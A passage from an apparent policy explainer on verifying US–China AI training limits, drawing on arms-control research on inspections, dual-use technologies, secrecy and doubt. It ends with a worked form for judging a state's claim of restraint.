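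[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is the gain B can expect. With invented values of 20 for S, 100 for G and 1 for k, A must notice at least 39% of attempts if each has a 10% chance of success, and about 94% if each has a 20% chance.

That gives a minimum level of monitoring. There is also a maximum, above which A would learn so much about B's weaknesses that it would gain more by exploiting them than by keeping the agreement. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Coe and Vaynman show that without the maximum, the two sides could always reach a deal, and monitoring would never have to be perfect.

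They use the model to explain several cases:

- Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could rely on spies and newspapers. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspections, which Britain opposed partly because they would have revealed how weak its forces were.
- Iraq most often obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that also protected him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman think this explains his obstruction better than the Iraq Survey Group's view that he wanted to keep Iran guessing.
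- In the INF talks, Washington first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. The final treaty gave inspectors narrower access. At one Soviet missile factory, a sensor could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

Coe and Vaynman also reply to Gallagher that domestic politics is difficult only because each side refuses the access that would satisfy the other side's hawks. This explanation fits Iraq and the INF talks better than it fits 1963. A government that could tolerate three visits by foreign inspectors might object to seven, but it is hard to believe that four extra visits would have exposed so much more. Bargaining and domestic opposition probably explain more of the 1963 failure.

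The model also needs an adjustment for AI. It assumes that if B succeeds, it will immediately reveal its new weapon to everyone in order to bargain with it. But B might prefer to use a forbidden AI model quietly, in which case A would have to rely even more on early detection.

### Telling permitted from prohibited uses

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why this conflict between access and secrecy is worse for some technologies than for others. They classify 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely each technology is used in the armed forces and the economy.

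| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects for a deal, as with long-range missiles from about 1970 | Deals that avoid or restrict inspections, as with warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Intrusive inspections that states can accept, as with nuclear material | A "dead zone" with almost no deals, as with cyber weapons and drones |

Anti-satellite weapons fell into the dead zone during the 1970s. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it, and the Soviet Union wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. Inspections might have helped, but they could have exposed other military and commercial secrets. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

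AI data centres seem to belong in the same part of the table. The same chips can switch from permitted to forbidden work almost immediately, and one building may serve shops, laboratories and the army. That is a serious warning, but it doesn't prove that a deal is impossible, because only five technologies in the study had both problems, and Vaynman and Volpe had to judge how to classify each one. The only agreement among the five, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspections.

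A technology can also move out of the dead zone or avoid it. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s its missiles were in silos while its space rockets stood on open pads, so American analysts could tell them apart. B could separate its uses in a similar way by serving customers only from racks without a fast network and putting permitted training at separate sites. Inspectors could then check how B had installed its chips and would need to see less of what the chips were doing.

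### How secrecy and doubt feed each other

Daley argues that in AI these problems reinforce one another. B fears that monitoring will reveal its secrets, so it restricts access. The restriction leaves A with doubts, and A's domestic critics use them to demand a higher standard. Meeting that standard requires more access, which makes B more worried.

As A gets better at analysing data, B may become less willing to supply any. Suppose B agrees to publish only the total chip-hours it uses each week. A could use an AI system to compare those totals with power use, job advertisements and research papers, and work out when B is preparing a new model. B also has to consider what future systems might infer from data that A has stored.

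Daley proposes three main remedies. The first is "filterability", separating the evidence of compliance from everything else that monitoring could reveal. Experts would test how much each channel leaks, including when A repeats its questions or combines the answers with other data. B could also check what A had collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced this leakage in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that their methods would work against a rival state.

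He would also have experts test alleged weaknesses against threats agreed beforehand, with independent replication. They would publish uncertainty ranges but could keep sensitive methods secret. This would make it harder for critics to treat every imaginable method of evasion as a fatal flaw, but only if both sides trusted the experts.

Joint technical exercises could begin before the governments agree on a treaty. An international group of seismologists spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the monitoring system for the 1996 test-ban treaty. Methods for verifying AI would need to be developed and updated much faster, because one that works this year may be useless after a change in how models are trained.

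Daley expects these measures to slow the loop but not end it. He argues from history, and nobody has tested his account on an AI agreement. The INF talks suggest that the loop isn't inevitable, since both governments settled for narrower access once they had a better way to protect their secrets. But they were counting missiles, which is easier than classifying computation.

### Three views of what would be enough

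People who think layered checks can be adequate rely on a combination of the kind Wasil and colleagues recommend, so no single check has to be perfect. To cheat, B would have to keep chips out of the suppliers' records, hide a building from satellites and electricity meters, and conceal the whole project from potential informants, all until it gained something worth the risk.

*Introducing Plan A*, an explanation of the AI Futures Project's proposal, reports an estimate that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips. If B could hide 1.5% of a million chips, it would have 15,000, less than half the number needed to finish the named run in 90 days. On this view, A needs only enough monitoring to make cheating not worth the risk for B.

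The opposing view is that no available regime is adequate if a hidden lead could be decisive. A country that misses a missile factory has time to inspect again, but one that had permanently lost control of events could not correct its mistake. With a 1% limit on doubt, A would need a search that nobody has shown to work against deliberate concealment. Even excellent monitoring might not deter B if B expected A to hesitate to call out violations. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to do so because it wants to protect the arms control process.

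This argument is strong if A would be safer racing. But racing could also end in disaster, so anyone who rejects every possible agreement has to show that racing is less risky.

Daley defends a more modest use of verification. Under the arrangement he examines, the United States and China would each declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it, but they could still carry out the runs. Each would be less likely to panic about what the other was doing, and discovering an undeclared run would serve as a warning. Even an imperfect system could be worth having, because neither side would have stopped its own development on the assumption that the system worked.

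In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues make a related case for preparing early. They aren't certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they include verification technology among the measures that governments would have little reason to regret if the worst risks never appeared. A country that waits until it wants a limit may have no way to check compliance.

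Warning doesn't stop a dangerous run, and it misses the routes to capability that don't require a large run. Daley also acknowledges that a leading country has little reason to take part if it expects its lead to become permanent. The arrangement is most plausible when both sides expect to keep developing AI and neither expects a small lead to last.

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions of fact:

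- **How long would a lead last?** If followers usually catch up within months, A can tolerate some missed violations and make good use of a warning. If the leader can keep its position indefinitely, both become much harder.
- **How small could a dangerous programme be?** Layered checks look strong against 100,000 hidden chips and weak against 1,000. The answer depends on how fast methods improve and how much a small project can copy.
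- **Do the layers fail together?** A and B could jointly hide some test sites and see whether the same ones escape most of the methods.
- **Would A respond in time?** Officials can rehearse this by timing themselves from a simulated alarm to a decision. The rehearsal would also show whether they act on unclear evidence or keep asking for more.
- **Can B prove compliance without exposing its secrets?** Experts can test each monitoring channel for leaks. If none protects B well enough, A may have to choose between a narrow warning system and no agreement.

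Even with evidence on these questions, governments would still have to make a political choice about how much risk to accept. Two governments could agree on every answer and still choose differently, as happened in 1963.

### A form for judging a proof of restraint

A should fill in its limits before it sees B's evidence, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the result. The entries below use the invented numbers from the running example. These numbers support holding back for a limited period if A can accept 5% doubt, but not if it can accept only 1%. Even at 5%, monitoring has to continue and A has to be able to respond to most later violations in time.

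| Item | What A should ask | Entry for B |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | What exactly does B say did not happen? | On day 90, no organisation in B holds a model whose weights received 1e26 or more arithmetic operations on the declared machines, counting inherited training and every training stage. |
| **Domain** | Which machines, dates and models does the claim cover? | 1,000,000 declared H100-equivalents for 90 days, plus models B already held. It leaves out exempt military sites, undeclared sites and computing abroad. |
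| **Evidence** | Who collected it, and could B have chosen what A saw? | Commitments published during the period, taps and a chip-hour ledger, 3,000 clean random checks, and one clean search for hidden sites. The search's 70% detection rate is a judgement, not a measurement. |
| **Unaccounted share** | Could the missing work contain the smallest violation that matters? | Up to 2.6% of declared capacity, or 26,000 chips. Exempt sites add 5,000. The total of 31,000 is just below the 32,000 needed, but training 4% faster than assumed would remove the margin. A hidden site of 10,000 chips would raise the total to 41,000. |
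| **Remaining doubt** | How likely is a violation after all the evidence? | 2.9% for a hidden programme now, or between 0.7% and 8.1% with other reasonable starting estimates. Including a new violation in the coming year gives 5.8%, or 3.9% if A can respond in time to two-thirds of those. |
| **Time to respond** | Can A detect, confirm, decide and act before B benefits? | A needs 111 days after an alarm about a hidden site, which needs 289 days for the run today but might need only 48 in a year. The declared fleet needs under three days, or about 29 with a tenfold slowdown. |
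| **Fallback measures** | What will A do if evidence is missing, unclear or bad? | Monitor declared chips continuously and cap their bandwidth. Search every 60 days and inspect suspect buildings within a week. Send disputed results to the agreed panel, with a deadline. Keep A's own run ready to start within days, protect existing models from theft, and review the FLOP limit every six months. |
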